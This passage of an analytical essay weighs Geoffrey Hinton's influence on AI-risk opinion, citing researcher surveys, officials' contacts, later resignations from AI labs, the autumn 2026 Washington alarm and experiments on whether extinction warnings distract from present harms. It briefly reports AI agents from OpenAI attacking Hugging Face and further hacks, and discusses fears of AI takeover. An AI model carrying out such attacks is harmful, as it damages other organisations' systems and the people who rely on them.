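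However, a median can stay the same while many people change their answers, because people answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose that 45% of researchers answer below 5%, 15% answer exactly 5%, and 40% answer above 5%. A tenth of the field could then switch to an answer above 5% before the median rose above 5%. The 2022 figures are also rough, since AI Impacts gave different versions of the extinction question to different people and only about 150 answered each version.

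The two groups of researchers also differed. AI Impacts recruited from more venues in 2023, and if people from the new venues were less worried, they could have offset a real increase in worry among the others. Only 15% of those with working email addresses replied, according to AI Impacts. People who care about AI risk might be more likely to reply, which would affect the level in both years more than the change between them. The organisation also tried a new version of the question limited to the next 100 years. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer to every version was 5% or 10%, so the result does not depend on one choice of words.

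Researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) expected human-level performance one to five decades sooner than those surveyed in 2022, depending on how the question defined it. Hinton had shortened his own estimate for similar reasons, after seeing what chatbots could do. Unlike the typical researcher, he then became much more afraid. This pattern suggests that researchers were reacting to the same models and weighing the danger for themselves, rather than mainly following Hinton.

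The surveys cannot rule out that Hinton persuaded a few hundred people, or that he made it respectable for people who were already worried to say so. An anonymous survey would not detect the second effect, because it measures what people believe, not what they are willing to tell colleagues.

### Officials who called, and what they quoted

Royle, citing Hinton's interview with The Guardian, reports that Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House had contacted Hinton by 4 May 2023. He expected to disappoint them. He called himself a socialist, said he tended to disagree with the American government about national security, and added, "I'm not a policy guy". In May 2024 he told the BBC that people in Downing Street had also consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income, which no British government has adopted.

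These contacts show that officials wanted to hear from him. They are weak evidence that he changed policy, because officials consult many people and Hinton is the only source for most of what he told them. He is also the source for Ma's report that senators responded well in September 2026 when he compared AI regulation to drug approval, and he is not the best judge of how his own remarks were received.

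Public documents from 2023 are more reliable evidence. By then, existential risk from AI was on what *Big bang, low bar* calls "surprising tables", including those of the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the Parliament. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in October, a week before his government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Both attributed it to hundreds of experts.

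Hinton's name headed that list of signatories, so he deserves some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and they had direct access to Sunak. All three met him on 24 May 2023, and Downing Street's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Without Hinton, the statement would still have had Bengio and the three chief executives, but not the one signatory whose departure from Google had just been on front pages around the world.

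Sanders is the official Hinton is most likely to have influenced in a lasting way. He contacted Hinton in the first week, interviewed him on stage at Georgetown University in November 2025 and invited him to brief senators ten months later. He went on to propose a ban on superintelligence. But Sanders had his own interest in the subject. He was already proposing a tax on robots when he first contacted Hinton, and The Hoya reports that at Georgetown they discussed AI replacing workers and widening inequality. Hinton may have convinced Sanders that superintelligence is dangerous, or Sanders may have found a famous scientist who already shared his views on billionaires.

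### Bengio and the people who resigned later

Yoshua Bengio is the most prominent researcher to change his mind about AI risk at about the same time as Hinton. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, about a month before Hinton left Google, so the dates do not support the idea that he followed Hinton. Press Herald noted this in its report on a July 2023 Senate hearing where Bengio testified, but also wrote that he had "joined" Hinton in becoming more concerned, which suggests that Hinton went first. The two have been friends and colleagues for decades and probably discussed the subject, so each may have influenced the other.

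Since 2023 other people have left AI companies and then criticised them in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he left partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and partly "so I could speak more freely about the industry" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

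That phrase is close to Hinton's explanation in 2023, but Kokotajlo did not mention Hinton in his opening statement to the senators. Kokotajlo had been publishing forecasts about AI since at least 2021, when Hinton still thought the danger was decades away. He also made a complaint about his employer that Hinton had taken care not to make about Google. He wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research and development from about half to perhaps 10%, whereas Hinton's best-known request is for a third of computing power to go to safety.

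Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and gave up his equity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes his post on X saying that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon was relying on his colleagues' beliefs, which he could learn by working with them. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. He could make that judgement about one company without Hinton's influence.

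None of the three is known to have cited Hinton as a reason for leaving. His example may still have influenced them without their knowing it, by making resignation seem more normal for a worried researcher. But researchers were resigning over safety before he left Google. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020, partly for that reason, and founded Anthropic.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

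Concern about AI rose sharply in Washington in September 2026. Hinton was there for part of that period, but the order of events suggests that other people started the rise in concern.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Hinton's part |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | None |
| 8 September | Coxon's post | None |
| 9 September | *Newsnight* asks about Evan Hubinger's estimate | Commentator |
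| 12–13 September | Heads of AI companies voice support for regulation | None |
| 16 September | Private briefing for senators | One of three speakers |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses more hacks | None |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo testifies to a Senate subcommittee | None |

According to Solender, Coxon "kicked off the frenzy", and several current Anthropic employees then supported him. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Solender's account of how this happened does not mention Hinton. In the video *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff (2026) instead points to warnings from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

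Hinton had been warning of much the same thing for three years. What was new was an actual attack by AI agents, and a group of people inside a leading company saying publicly what they expected the company to build. An employee who criticises their own industry gives something up by doing so, and can describe what is happening there now. Hinton could no longer offer that kind of evidence after he left Google in 2023.

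Hinton may still have mattered earlier, by making the idea of an AI takeover familiar. A congressman who had heard for three years that a Nobel laureate feared one might have taken Coxon more seriously than he would have in 2022. This is plausible but very hard to test, because it would require comparing such members of Congress with others who had never heard of Hinton, and there may not be many.

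The warnings did not persuade everyone. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Gold and Wu found no consensus in Congress despite the companies' apparent agreement, and reported that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, preferred a "partnership" with AI companies. Even sudden alarm over an attack did not produce a law that autumn, so it would be unreasonable to expect Hinton's interviews to have produced one.

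### The charge that he distracted people

Some critics say Hinton's talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Margaret Mitchell, who lost her job at Google soon after Gebru did, told the Associated Press that he was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off". Those things included discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography of women (Fortune, 2023).

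These harms were well documented by then. Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. According to Rolling Stone India, the programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. Detroit police also held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant because facial recognition had matched her to someone else, according to the same article.

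Whittaker's version of the objection is about power. She told Fast Company that stories about conscious machines distract people from the fact that "a handful of corporations" decide what AI does and whom it serves. She also complained that the public had ignored women, particularly Black women, until it could hear the warning "from the father". Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead an ethics team at Twitter, argued that people who fear an AI apocalypse tend to be rich, white or male enough to escape ordinary injustice. Their privilege may explain why they worry, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

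The personal charge against Hinton is that he stayed silent when Google pushed Gebru out. He did not explain his silence to CNN in May 2023, but that August he told Rolling Stone that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he had decided not to comment because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about what had happened. This is a fair reason for not taking sides on a disputed dismissal, but a weaker one for saying nothing, since he could have defended researchers' freedom to publish criticism of language models without deciding who was right about her emails. Whittaker thinks such silence amounts to "tacitly endorsing" a workplace that punishes people for raising concerns.

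Hinton maintained in Rolling Stone that digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he said these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He had listed them among AI's dangers at a conference in Toronto in June 2023, and he suggested that developers aim for systems less biased than the people they replace, because a program's decisions are easier to measure. So it is unfair to say that he ignored present harms, though he ranked them lower and has spent most of his own time on the threat he ranked highest.

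### Experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments that tested whether such warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms. The experiments took place in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

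In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In Study 2, they rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be, and in Study 3, they rated all three. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
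| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
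| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The adjustment accounts for this.

Reading five headlines with such warnings modestly raised people's rating of AI's capacity for existential harm, by about a quarter of a point out of five. Nearly all ratings of immediate harm rose slightly or stayed the same, which suggests that the warnings did not distract people from those harms. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. It was probably a fluke, because it did not recur in Study 3, which had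 4,800 participants and was partly an attempt to repeat it.

Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Hinton frightened the public into forgetting about bias and jobs. But the experiments used anonymous headlines and measured opinions immediately afterwards, so they cannot show the effect of a famous scientist repeating a warning for three years. People can also rate both dangers highly in a survey, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space, so coverage of one danger may still displace coverage of the other.

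### Distraction in governments

Whittaker and the others could accept all these results and still say that governments were distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which count against the idea that individuals get distracted but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that an influential policy agenda can make documented harms less visible.

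*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In this version, such talk makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and so leaves less attention for present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, anyone making the charge would still have to show that the investment reduced work on present harms.

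The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Buolamwini was among the experts who met President Biden that summer to discuss AI, and she raised the case of a man police had wrongly arrested. In October Biden signed an executive order that covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models, so the American government was evidently able to consider both kinds of issue.

Britain is a better example for the critics. Sunak's summit at Bletchley concentrated on the most advanced models and the catastrophes they might cause. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter complaining that it had excluded the communities and workers whom AI affected most. Places at the two-day meeting were limited, so the guest list had to favour some concerns over others. But Sunak's government drew up the list, and by then he had heard about the risk of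 extinction from the heads of three AI companies as well as from Hinton.
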